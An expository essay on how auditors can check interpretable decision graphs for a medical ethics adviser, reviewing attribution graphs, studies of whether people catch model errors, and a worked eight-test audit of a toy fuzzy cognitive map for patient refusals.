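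The paper leaves the training of a model on the graph to later work, so the graph's links don't show how any existing model decides. The paper calls the graph auditable because anyone can trace a winning value back to the people who proposed and supported it, which is true and valuable. It also sketches a chatbot that retrieves a suitable card for each reply, so that a user can see which value the reply was meant to draw on. The retrieved card is part of the program's input, but it may not have shaped the reply. An auditor could test whether it did by swapping the card and checking whether the advice changes. She could also use the graph as a standard to compare the advice with.

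### Tracing links inside the model

Attribution graphs come closest to what an auditor wants, because researchers build them from the model's internal activity as it answers a particular prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025), from Anthropic, introduced the method. Researchers first train a "replacement model" and trace that instead of tracing the original directly. In the replacement model, sparse features take over from the layers of neurons that do much of the original's processing. Each feature reads the model's activity at one layer and writes to that layer and all later ones. Training rewards the features for reproducing the neurons' output and penalizes them for being active too often.

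For a given prompt, the researchers run the original model and record its attention patterns, which determine how much information each word takes from earlier words. They hold these patterns fixed, along with the factors that rescale activity between layers, so the features affect one another additively. The number on a link is the first feature's activity multiplied by the strength of its connection to the second, and the numbers on all the links into a feature add up to its total input.

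This is simpler than an FCM, where the effect of a link changes with the slope of the curve. But the numbers in an attribution graph apply to only one prompt, because the attention patterns and active features change with each patient's notes. A hospital would therefore need a separate graph for each case, whereas an FCM uses the same weights for every patient. The links also show only direct effects. To find which features matter most overall, Ameisen and colleagues use a matrix inverse to sum over all the paths, a calculation much like the formula for total influence in an FCM.

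The replacement is imperfect, so the graph includes error nodes, which supply whatever the features do not reproduce. Suppose a model decides to respect a patient's refusal, with the following made-up contributions to that decision.

| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Feature for a capable patient | +3.0 |
| Feature for a large medical benefit | -1.0 |
| Words of the prompt, directly | +0.5 |
| Error node | +1.5 |
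| Total | +4.0 |

The total is exact only because the error node makes up the difference. That node supplies more than a third of the total here, and no edges lead into it, so a reader can't tell what it contains. If the patient's age affected the decision through the error node, the graph would look the same as if age had played no part.

Ameisen and colleagues studied an 18-layer language model. Without error nodes, the largest replacement model for it gave the same most likely next word as the original for only half of the prompts. Adding error nodes makes the match perfect by construction, so a perfect match is not evidence that the features are right.

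A small replacement error doesn't guarantee a faithful graph either. Suppose one part of a model doubles its input, and the training texts contain only the inputs 1, 2 and 3. Three features that each recognize one of these numbers and write the matching output (2, 4 or 6) would reproduce the outputs perfectly. The graph would show a lookup table even though the model multiplies, and the difference would appear only with an input outside the training texts, such as 4. Hoffman's weighted sum of a doctor's verdicts has the same weakness.

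### What the graph leaves out

Fixing the attention patterns hides part of the decision. A note might record that the patient refuses treatment and the family wants it. If the model attends mostly to the sentence about the family, that may be the whole reason it recommends treatment. The attribution graph shows information from that sentence reaching the answer, but not why the model attended to it.

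The graph also contains only active features. If something in the prompt suppressed a feature representing the patient's refusal, the graph omits that feature, even though its suppression may explain the recommendation.

People decide what each feature stands for by looking at texts that activate it, and they usually combine features with similar roles into a single node so that the graph fits on a page. A label such as "patient's wishes" may therefore cover ten features that differ in ways the labeler thought unimportant. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* tries to automate this step by testing features on additional prompts, but so far only on one small model and short factual prompts.

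Some links are spurious. One can get connections that hold for all prompts by ignoring how active the features are and looking only at the weights between them. But a model has far more features than dimensions in which to represent them, so their directions overlap by accident. If three unrelated features share a plane, the furthest apart they can all be is 120 degrees, which gives each a connection of -0.5 to the other two. Many of these connections have no effect because the two features are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues use statistics on joint activity to filter them out. An auditor who read the unfiltered weights would find many links between concepts that are never active together.

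Anthropic acknowledges the method's limits. It says in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. Lindsey and colleagues report that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are the successful cases.

### Would another researcher find the same graph?

If features are real parts of a model, separate searches should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and the same texts, changing only the random starting values. In a large autoencoder for Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features recurred across runs. An older autoencoder design produced more stable features. They conclude that the features are a useful way of dividing up a model's activity rather than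 a list of what the model truly uses.

The experiment did not test the features used in attribution graphs, which come from a related but different kind of network. It still gives an auditor good reason to train the replacement model more than once. If one replacement model's graph attributes a recommendation to "patient's age" and another's attributes it to "frailty", the hospital has learned that the replacement models differ, but it doesn't yet know why its adviser overrode the refusal.

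The circuits, the sets of connected parts that together produce a behaviour, are not unique either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) studied networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. Many different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, a single circuit often had several valid interpretations, and different algorithms fitted the same network. The problem of identifiability therefore arose even though the researchers knew the network's weights exactly.

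Some of these explanations are compatible. Suppose two routes in a model can each produce "respect the refusal" without the other. Two researchers who each keep a different route will both reproduce the decision. Each has found a route that works, but would be wrong to conclude that the other doesn't matter. Disagreement about what a part computes is more serious, because the two explanations then predict different advice for some new patient. Testing the model on that patient's case can help researchers choose between them.

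### Interventions and simpler models

The best evidence for attribution graphs comes from such tests. When Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph shows features for Texas between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". In a medical example, the model suggested asking a pregnant patient about symptoms of preeclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure, although the prompt never named the condition. When they suppressed the features for preeclampsia, the model suggested a question that fitted a different diagnosis.

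These changes affect the original model, so they avoid the objection that the graph describes only a replacement model. No map extracted from a text has passed a comparable test. The interventions show that the named features influence the answer as the graph indicates. They don't rule out other important routes to the answer, or show that the same features decide the next patient's case.

Other researchers can now repeat such work. The software library *circuit-tracer* computes attribution graphs for models with public weights and lets users set features to any value and see the result. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring these graphs, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind. The researchers compare the work to biology because nobody designed the mechanisms inside these models, so they have to discover them by experiment.

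OpenAI has tried to make the model itself simple enough to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models in which almost all the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. They then removed every part of the model that a given task didn't need. One task was to end quoted text in a computer program with the right kind of quotation mark. In the circuit that remained, one neuron detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single marks from double ones, and an attention step copies this information to the end of the text. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

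Such a circuit needs no replacement model or error node, because its links are the model's own weights. Removing it destroys the model's ability to do the task, which is strong evidence that the model uses that circuit. However, sparser weights make a model easier to read but less capable, and Gao and colleagues had not found a way to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A model that could advise on a patient's refusal would have to be far larger.

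Ordinary models may also be easier to read than they look, because most of their neurons may have one main function. Researchers began training sparse features because they believed that a single neuron mixes unrelated concepts.

If so, researchers could use neurons as the nodes of an attribution graph. Neurons are parts of the original model, so they don't depend on the random start of a second training run, and there would be no replacement error. People would still have to label the neurons and explain where the model directs its attention. Even a small share of neurons with mixed jobs would matter. If a decision runs through 20 neurons and each independently has a 90% chance of having one main job, the chance that all 20 do is only 12%. An auditor would have to find the exceptions, since a neuron labeled "patient refuses" might also respond to the patient's age.

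## Do people who can read the graph catch its errors?

Someone who calls a model interpretable is making a claim about its readers, and researchers can test that claim. For example, they can test whether a model is simulatable in Lipton's sense by asking people to work through its calculation and counting how many succeed.

Understanding a graph involves at least four abilities, and a person may have one without the others. In the logistic toy map of the patient who refuses treatment, reading a link means understanding that, with a weight of -0.7, respect for the refusal counts against treatment. Predicting an output means estimating how strongly the map will recommend treatment before seeing the number. Spotting an error means noticing that capacity strengthens the recommendation to treat, although a capable patient's refusal should count for more. Correcting it means finding a change that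 repairs this fault without causing another. METHAD's makers expect ethicists who read its links to spot its errors, which assumes that people who can read links can also spot errors.

### One bedroom and three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiments on this question. In them, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. One version of the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another used six more inputs. Some people saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only its predicted price. The two versions gave the same rounded price for almost every apartment, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

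In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at predicting its prices. But they followed its prices no more closely than other people followed those of the eight-input model with hidden weights, even though following the model would have made their own estimates more accurate.

The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's price was much too high, because each extra bathroom added $350,000 regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this price than people who could not, so seeing the weights made them worse at correcting the mistake. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

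In the third experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. Seeing the weights then neither helped nor hurt. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people in the earlier experiments from the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They tested this on 800 more people by warning some of them about the combination. People who saw the weights again did worse if they weren't warned. Among those who were warned, the difference essentially disappeared, and people corrected more of the error.

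In METHAD, the case comparable to the third bathroom was the patient who refuses a highly beneficial treatment. A doctor treating such a patient might find each link in the graph sensible and miss what is unusual about the patient. A warning could help, but someone has to know in advance which cases need one.

The experiments also contain some evidence in favour of visible weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the unusual apartments by looking at the model's weights and noticing how much a bathroom added to the predicted price. They point out that this would have been harder with a black box. Reading the weights therefore helped experts searching for a case where the model would fail, though it did not help laypeople judging one apartment after another.

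### Data scientists and the 38-year-olds

Even experts can miss a fault. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six worked with a generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per input, and five used SHAP scores to explain a more complicated model. The additive model is easier to read than a fuzzy cognitive map because each input affects the prediction only through its own curve, not through other inputs.

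The researchers had planted four faults in the data. For example, they had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. Predicted income therefore jumped at 38. Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything wrong, and one of the others said that "Age 38 seems to have the highest positive influence on income". Between one and four people noticed each fault, for a total of 11 detections out of a possible 44, even though Kaur and colleagues counted any expression of confusion or suspicion as a detection. On average, the participants rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

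A survey tested how well 197 people with experience in machine learning could read the charts. For each type of chart, at most 5.6% could accurately say what the score on an axis stood for. Kaur and colleagues showed some participants charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but were no less likely to call it ready for use. About two thirds of all participants rated it as ready.

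People with more experience read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to use the model. People given the additive model read their charts better than those given SHAP scores, and the rearranged names lowered their confidence more. A simpler model and more experience both seem to help, but neither made most people suspicious enough to decide against using the model.

### How many concepts are too many?

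People also make more mistakes about the case itself when the list of concepts is longer. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, showed 125 people photographs of places, such as bedrooms, with explanations that were weighted sums of concepts. Participants marked which concepts they could see in a photograph, and the program calculated a score for each of four types of place from their answers. A fourth group saw example images instead of concepts.

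| Explanation | Concepts recognized | Model's answer predicted | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

The researchers made the test easier by having the program do the arithmetic and by using only photographs for which the correct concepts lead to the model's answer, so anyone who marked every concept correctly would have scored 100%. Participants did better than the 25% expected from guessing among four places, so the concepts were informative, but hardly more informative than a few examples.

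Most participants (82%) preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32. That limit reflects participants' preferences more than their performance, since recognition had already dropped by 11 points between 8 and 16 concepts. METHAD uses twenty questions about each patient, which falls between 16 and 32, but a doctor who knows the patient has a different task from a participant looking for a lamp in an unfamiliar photograph.

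The number of inputs may matter less for other tasks. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that it affected how well people could tell which of two models was more accurate. The simplest explanation method, a linear model, worked best.

### When concepts helped

Two experiments in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) provide better evidence for showing people the concepts behind a decision. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people told two species of sparrow apart. The models in both experiments decided from a weighted sum of six concepts, such as "time pressure" for the emails and "striped chest" for the birds.

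Each person judged ten emails or ten birds, and the model was wrong about two of the ten. One group had no help, and another saw the model's answer. A third group also saw which concepts the model had detected, and a fourth could change those concepts and watch the answer update. The table gives the share of correct judgments.

| Help from the model | Emails | Birds | Birds the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
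| None | 76% | 73% | 74% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% | 85% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% |
| Answer and concepts people could change | 83% | 83% | 89% |

On the emails the model got wrong, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer. This is the clearest sign in these studies that named concepts help people resist a model's mistakes, but the difference is barely statistically significant.

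The results for birds are less encouraging. Everybody saw eight birds that the model got right and two that it got wrong. The table implies that, on the two it got wrong, people were correct about 69% of the time without help, 55% with the model's answer, and 50% with the answer and fixed concepts. Rounding could shift each figure by four or five points, and Bogani and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups on these birds. But there is no sign that seeing the concepts protected people from the model's errors about birds. People may have been better able to challenge the model's answers about emails because they read emails every day.

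Bogani and colleagues recommend such models for tasks that people find difficult, with concepts that are easy to identify. The bird task had both features and the email task had neither, so we cannot tell from the two experiments which feature matters. An ethical adviser would combine a difficult task with concepts that people do not always judge alike, such as "decisional capacity". Neither experiment tested that combination.

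### Changing the concepts

People who could change the concepts were more likely to change those the model had got wrong than those it had got right. In the bird experiment, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones. For emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. At least two thirds of the wrong concepts therefore went uncorrected, partly because about a third of the people in these groups never changed anything.

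For birds, people were right 88% of the time when they had changed at least one concept and 79% of the time when they had not. For emails, changing concepts made no difference. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that the people who made changes may simply have been more motivated, but reply that motivation should then have made a difference in the email experiment too.

Smaller experiments by Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, suggest why a correct change may not help. Twelve clinicians with dermatology expertise diagnosed ten skin images using a model that diagnosed seven of them correctly. Seven of the clinicians made 93 changes to the concepts, but only 14 of these changed the model's diagnosis. The changes generally preserved or improved the accuracy of the concept values, but mostly did not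 improve the model's diagnoses.

Furby and colleagues conclude that the model and the clinicians relied on the concepts in different ways. Concept leakage could have the same effect, because entering the true value removes any other information the score contained. In either case, the clinician can correct a node's value and still get a wrong diagnosis.

Furby and colleagues also had 104 people play blackjack with advice from a model. Showing people the concepts behind the advice, such as the total value of their cards, helped them choose the best move. With the more accurate of two models, the share of best moves rose from 85% to 91%. Letting people change the concepts did not significantly improve their choices further. When people changed the concepts, they agreed with the model's final advice 83% of the time, compared with 77% when they didn't, and Furby and colleagues warn that some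 of this trust was misplaced. Each group had only 13 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

### Nobody has tested the readers of a fuzzy cognitive map

No published study seems to have given people a trained FCM and asked them to predict its output, find a fault in it or repair it. *A Generic Tool for Building Fuzzy Cognitive Map Systems* reports a usability test, but only of the software for building and running maps. Zakaria proposed that doctors correct the links of a diagnostic map and gave a worked example, but did not report a trial.

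Studies of other graphs have focused on understanding and prediction. *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (2024) evaluated explanations of a small Bayesian network, a graph whose links stand for probabilities. Most participants found the visual aids very helpful, but most had training in computer science or engineering, and their ratings don't show whether the aids help people catch errors. In *CausalXRL* (2026), people watched a computer-controlled player in a game, listed which things they thought affected which, compared their list with a causal graph learned from the same game, and then predicted what would happen a few steps later. *VisionLogic* (2025) asked people to predict an image classifier's decisions after studying explanations of earlier ones.

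The table shows which abilities the main experiments tested.

| Experiment | What people worked with | Reading | Predicting | Spotting errors | Correcting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Weights of a price formula | No | Yes | Yes | Final price only |
| Kaur and colleagues | Curves or importance scores | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Weighted concepts | No | Yes | No | No |
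| Bogani and colleagues | Detected concepts | No | No | Yes | Concept values |
| Furby and colleagues | Detected concepts | No | No | Indirectly | Concept values |

No one in these studies repaired a weight, which someone correcting METHAD by hand would have to do. The weights people saw also came from weighted sums, in which each input has one fixed effect. An FCM adds indirect routes, a nonlinear function at every node and sometimes loops, so its readers would probably find prediction harder than the people pricing apartments did.

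However, many of these participants were laypeople who earned a few dollars and spent less than a minute on each case. A professional who spends a week on one graph, with access to the program, may do much better. The experiments are better evidence about a nurse or doctor who consults a graph during a shift than about such a specialist.

### Weights that people do not have

To find errors in METHAD's weights, even a skilled reader would have to compare them with ethicists' judgments, but people may not weigh considerations in a way that fixed weights can express.

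For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a donated kidney. Each person compared three pairs of imaginary patients who differed in things like expected years of life gained, time on the waiting list and number of dependents. The interviewers asked people for their reasons and then had them rate how well several decision strategies matched their own.

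Many interviewees said that giving each feature a weight and adding up the results came closest to what they did. This gives weighted models some support. But when the interviewers asked for the weights, people could say which features mattered more but gave no precise numbers.

Their reasoning also varied more than a weighted sum allows. Half of them used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature. Some ignored waiting time until it reached about five years, when they thought life on dialysis became dangerous. Two said that a patient's children counted only if the children, or the patient, were young. In hard cases, some chose the patient who was better on a single important feature, while others awarded points. Four people changed their minds during the interview about whether a feature mattered, and six were unsure of some of their judgments.

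One participant cared whether a patient had dependents but not whether there were one or two. Suppose this person gives a patient one point for having any dependents. If patients with none, one and two are equally common, the best-fitting straight line adds half a point per dependent. That is half a point too little for the first dependent and half a point too much for the second. The person could not sensibly answer yes or no if asked whether 0.5 is the right weight.

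An FCM can do better with an added concept, "has dependents", whose steep activation function jumps from low to high at the first dependent and then stays nearly flat. But the moral judgment that a second child makes almost no difference is then in the curve, so someone comparing the weights with their own views would not find it.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that a model can be interpretable without matching how people decide. They think decision rules fit thresholds better, but expect that covering every situation would take too many rules and that each person would need a different set. The interviews do not show that weighted sums predict people's choices badly. As Hoffman found with clinicians, a formula can match someone's verdicts without matching their reasoning. The interviews also rely on what 20 laypeople said about themselves, and professional ethicists might have steadier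 views.

Those 20 people had clear opinions about particular patients even when they could not put a number on a feature. Keswani and colleagues learned more about how people decided from the reasons they gave while choosing between two patients than from their later descriptions of their strategy.

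## What must an audit check, and which graphs pass?

People can judge particular cases more easily than weights, so an auditor can ask the hospital what its adviser should do in certain kinds of case instead of asking ethicists to approve numbers. She can then check whether the adviser does it. The evidence she needs depends on which of four questions she has to answer.

| Question | Evidence needed | What a weighted graph can supply |
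|---|---|---|
| Are the outputs acceptable? | Outputs for realistic cases, judged by people who did not build the system | Quick results for any number of cases |
| Does the stated process produce them? | The program itself, records of past decisions, and experiments on the program | Every step of the calculation, if the graph takes the decision |
| Did someone with authority approve the trade-offs? | A written policy that says which consideration prevails and when, and who adopted it | Behaviour to compare with the policy, but no approval |
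| Can an affected person contest a decision? | Reasons for the particular case, a way to correct the facts, and someone who can change the result | The changes in the facts that would reverse the result |

A system can do well on one question and badly on another. A neural network that nobody can read may give acceptable advice in every test, and an auditor can establish that without examining labels or weights. A graph may run exactly as its makers describe, yet its advice may still override patients' wishes in a way that nobody at the hospital agreed to.

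The graph helps least in checking whether a hospital has approved the system's trade-offs. METHAD learned from casebooks and its makers' own ethicists, and installing it would not mean that a hospital had approved the resulting trade-offs. But Meier and colleagues state several requirements that a hospital could adopt and an auditor could test. For example, if nobody knows what the patient wants, the recommendation should depend only on the answers about benefit and harm. Changing the answer on whether the patient is of age should then not change the output.

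To contest a decision, people need more than a correct calculation and a diagram. Someone at the hospital has to receive the complaint, correct the record and have the power to depart from the output. Meier and colleagues cite research showing that people care about the fairness of a procedure as much as about its result, and conclude that users should be able to change as many of the inputs as possible.

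### Eight tests and what counts as failure

The order of the tests matters because failing an early one can make the later ones pointless. For example, if the graph does not produce the decision, its total influences do not describe the system that does.

| Test | What counts as failure |
|---|---|
| 1. Confirm that the graph takes the decision | The graph cannot account for past decisions, or the advice stays the same when someone disables the graph |
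| 2. Obtain the full model | The auditor cannot reproduce recorded outputs |
| 3. Retrain it and report the spread of the weights | Models that fit the training cases equally well disagree about a case the policy covers |
| 4. Compute total influence over realistic cases | A consideration pushes the output in a direction the policy does not allow |
| 5. Intervene on each concept | A concept that should be able to change the decision cannot, or entering a concept's true value changes a decision that was right |
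| 6. Try cases where values conflict | The output contradicts the policy |
| 7. Calculate the range each node can reach | A value the policy requires is out of reach, or a value it forbids is within reach |
| 8. Record what the graph omits | Two cases that the policy treats differently have the same inputs |

A small map in the style of METHAD, with invented numbers, shows how the tests work. The inputs are medical benefit, decisional capacity and refusal, each held at its given value. Benefit feeds "beneficence" with a weight of +0.9. Capacity and refusal each feed "respect the refusal" with a weight of +0.4. The output, "treat", has incoming weights of +0.9 from "beneficence" and -0.3 from "respect the refusal". Each of these three non-input nodes takes the weighted sum s of its inputs and computes f(5 × (s - 0.5)), where f is the logistic function. An output of 0.5 or more means treatment.

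The hospital's policy has two parts. Doctors must not treat a capable patient who refuses, however large the benefit. A patient's capacity must not count against a treatment that the patient has not refused.

### From the program to the weights

For the first test, the auditor takes past cases from the hospital's records and checks whether the graph's output, with the threshold of 0.5, accounts for each recommendation. She also changes a weight in a copy of the program and checks whether the advice changes in some case. If the hospital produces its advice with a language model and uses the graph only to explain it, she should stop here and report that the graph is a surrogate.

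An auditor needs the full model, including the weights, all the settings that the drawing does not show, and the code that turns a doctor's answers into node values. She also needs to know what the nodes stand for. *Behavioral Analysis of Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2024) describes how a French bank gave outside researchers several maps but kept secret what most of them represented. The researchers found it difficult or impossible to determine whether the maps were correct. METHAD's makers, by contrast, published the meaning of the nodes but not the weights.

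Next she retrains the map. Suppose three training runs give the link from "respect the refusal" to "treat" weights of -0.1, -0.3 and -0.5, while the other weights stay the same. All three versions agree with the ethicists on every training case, but none of those cases involves a capable patient who refuses a highly beneficial treatment. For that patient, the outputs are 0.74, 0.56 and 0.36. The map fails because whether the hospital respects the refusal depends on which version it installed. Differences in a weight matter less when all the versions give the same decisions.

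The hospital installed the version with -0.3. The table shows its outputs and those of two attempted repairs.

| Patient | Installed map | Link changed to -0.7 | Link and curve changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit 1, capable, refuses | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Benefit 1, capable, does not refuse | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Benefit 1, not capable, refuses | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Benefit 1, not capable, does not refuse | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
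| Benefit 0.9, capable, does not refuse | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.76 |

The installed map also fails the test of total influence. Gaining capacity lowers the output from 0.79 to 0.71 for a patient who has refused nothing, which the policy does not allow. Each link looks sensible, but capacity partly activates "respect the refusal" even without a refusal.

For the fifth test, the auditor sets "respect the refusal" by hand and leaves benefit at 1. The output falls below 0.5 only if she sets the node above 0.976, but the highest value the node can reach in operation is 0.82, when a capable patient refuses. So when benefit is at its maximum, the concept that should protect the patient can never change the decision. If a trained network had supplied the concept values, she would also replace them with values from independent experts to check whether the network's values carried information beyond the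 labelled concepts.

The conflict test is the simplest and gives the clearest result. For a capable patient who refuses a highly beneficial treatment, the map's output is 0.56, so it recommends treatment against the patient's will. The policy forbids this without exception, so the map fails on this one case, whatever its average accuracy.

### A repair that causes another fault

Strengthening the link from "respect the refusal" to "treat" corrects the failed case but magnifies the unwanted effect of capacity. With a weight of -0.7, the output for the capable patient who refuses drops to 0.20. For a capable patient who wants a treatment with a benefit of 0.9, the output is now 0.47, so the advice is not to treat. The output for an otherwise identical patient without capacity is 0.72. An auditor who repeated only the failed test would have approved this version.

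Changing the curve works better. If the sum that enters "respect the refusal" goes through f(20 × (s - 0.6)) instead, the node is at 0.98 when a capable patient refuses and at 0.02 when only capacity or only refusal is present, so it behaves almost like the rule "capable and refuses". The last column of the table shows the results. Capacity still lowers the output slightly, from 0.812 to 0.802, and the hospital has to decide whether its policy allows such a small effect.

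The steeper curve also determines which patients may refuse treatment, so somebody should approve its midpoint of 0.6, which an engineer chose to fix a fault. METHAD's scale for capacity has four steps, which we can place at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If the patient refuses a treatment with a benefit of 1, the repaired map gives 0.68 for a marginally capable patient and 0.21 for a moderately capable one, so the refusal begins to count between these two steps.

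### Bounds that hold for every case

Testing individual cases cannot rule out a bad result in an untested case, but the bounds that Concepción and colleagues introduced in *Unveiling the Dynamic Behavior of Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* sometimes can. You can calculate them by hand for a small map.

Every concept starts with the widest range its activation function allows, such as 0 to 1. The lowest sum that can enter a concept is then

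Σ (positive weight × sender's lower bound) + Σ (negative weight × sender's upper bound)

Swapping the lower and upper bounds gives the highest possible sum. The auditor applies the activation function to both sums to get the concept's new range, does the same for every other concept, and repeats the process until the ranges stop shrinking. Concepción and colleagues stop when two successive sets of ranges differ by less than 0.00001. The method requires activation functions that never decrease and never go below zero, so it works with the logistic function but not with the hyperbolic tangent in its usual form.

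The auditor does not need to know the starting values. The bounds also hold for maps that cycle, because they cover every later round, not only a fixed point. An auditor who has the drawing and the curve but no weights can still compute bounds by assuming that each weight could be anything from -1 to 1. With the plain logistic function, a node with one incoming link must then end up between 0.27 and 0.73.

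To check a policy, the auditor can narrow the ranges of the inputs. In the repaired map, she fixes capacity and refusal at 1 and lets benefit range from 0 to 1. The upper bound for "treat" is then 0.12, so the map respects every refusal by a fully capable patient at every level of benefit, including levels absent from the training and test cases. This is much stronger evidence than a high score on a sample of refusals, but it still depends on the doctor having entered the patient's capacity correctly.

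A map can have a bound above the limit without being faulty, because the calculation can combine extremes that never occur together. In the first toy map, for example, capacity raises "recommend treatment" directly and lowers it through "respect the refusal". Under the plain logistic function, the bounds for the recommendation are 0.38 and 0.51, but its actual range is 0.41 to 0.48. The upper bound combines the direct effect of full capacity with the indirect effect of no capacity, which cannot occur in the same patient.

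Splitting the range of capacity can solve this. The recommendation's upper bound is 0.463 when capacity is between 0 and 0.5, and 0.495 when capacity is between 0.5 and 1, so the recommendation never reaches the threshold of 0.5. Concepción and colleagues use the term "covering" for the share of a node's possible range that its bounds span. When the covering is low, an auditor knows that the node may be unable to produce the decisions the hospital wants.

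Designers can also start from the bounds. *Learning of Fuzzy Cognitive Map models without data* presents an algorithm for control systems that needs no training cases. Experts specify an interval for each concept, and the algorithm looks for weights that keep the concept inside it. This works well for a quantity such as the pressure in a tank, which must always stay within limits. A medical adviser needs limits that depend on the case, since "treat" should be low when a patient with the capacity to decide refuses treatment, and high for many other patients. An output can also stay within an approved interval while responding to the wrong facts.

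### What the graph leaves out

The repaired map has no concept for an advance directive. A patient who has lost capacity but wrote a clear refusal last year therefore has the same inputs as a patient who wrote nothing, and the map recommends treatment for both. Meier and colleagues say that a valid directive should normally be followed unconditionally. If the hospital's policy agrees, the map fails the last test, and the hospital must either add the concept or not use the map for such patients.

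Omissions can also distort the weights of the concepts that remain. Meier and colleagues write that without an input for losses in quality of life, METHAD would have learned to recommend a treatment whenever the patient consented and the gain in life expectancy was large enough. Some patients would gain a year of life only by enduring excruciating pain. An inspector could not find this fault by checking the existing links, because the problem is a missing node.

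The auditor can look for omissions by asking clinicians for pairs of patients they would treat differently, then checking whether the patients in each pair have the same inputs. METHAD leaves questions of cost to its users, which is reasonable if somebody at the hospital settles them.

### Scorecards

Some designs, such as scorecards, make most of these tests easy. A scorecard gives whole-number points for a few facts and adds them up. Doctors have long used one called CHADS₂, which Gage and colleagues published in 2001, to estimate stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, a kind of irregular heartbeat. Heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more each add one point, and an earlier stroke adds two. In a study of 1,733 patients, the stroke rate rose from 1.9 per 100 patients a year at a score of 0 to 18.2 at a score of 6.

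Anyone can calculate a CHADS₂ score without a computer. Diabetes always adds one point, so its total influence on the score is printed on the card. The score is a whole number from 0 to 6. CHADS₂ predicts strokes but does not determine who should take blood thinners. These drugs prevent strokes but can cause serious bleeding, so the score at which treatment starts is a trade-off that someone still has to approve.

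Restricting the points to whole numbers does not make them unique either. In *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* (2016), Ustun and Rudin introduced a method that searches for the best points directly instead of rounding the weights of another model. The method can prove that no card of the permitted size does better by the chosen measure. Another card with different points may still do equally well, so the auditor should ask for the alternatives.

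A scorecard for refusals needs careful wording because points for one item can offset points for another. Suppose the benefits of a treatment can earn up to 6 points and the hospital treats at 3 or more. The item "a capable patient refuses" must then subtract at least 4 points, or a large benefit could still bring the total to 3. If the card listed capacity and refusal as separate items, capable patients would lose points for being capable, as they did in the illustrative map. It is simpler to check for a capable refusal before adding up points, and to skip the card if there is one.

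### Additive models

An additive model replaces the points with a curve for each input. Age, for instance, can have little effect up to 60 and a growing effect after that. The model adds up the values of the curves, so each input affects the result only through its own curve and there are no indirect routes to calculate.

The best-known evidence for these models comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), in which Caruana and colleagues predicted which patients with pneumonia would die. Their additive models were about as accurate as less readable methods. In the data, patients with asthma were less likely to die than others because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A system that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. In an additive model, doctors can see the effect of asthma on its own and remove it.

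People can miss a problem even when it is visible, as the data scientists who overlooked the 38-year-olds did. Removing the asthma term may not remove the whole effect, because inputs correlated with asthma can carry part of it.

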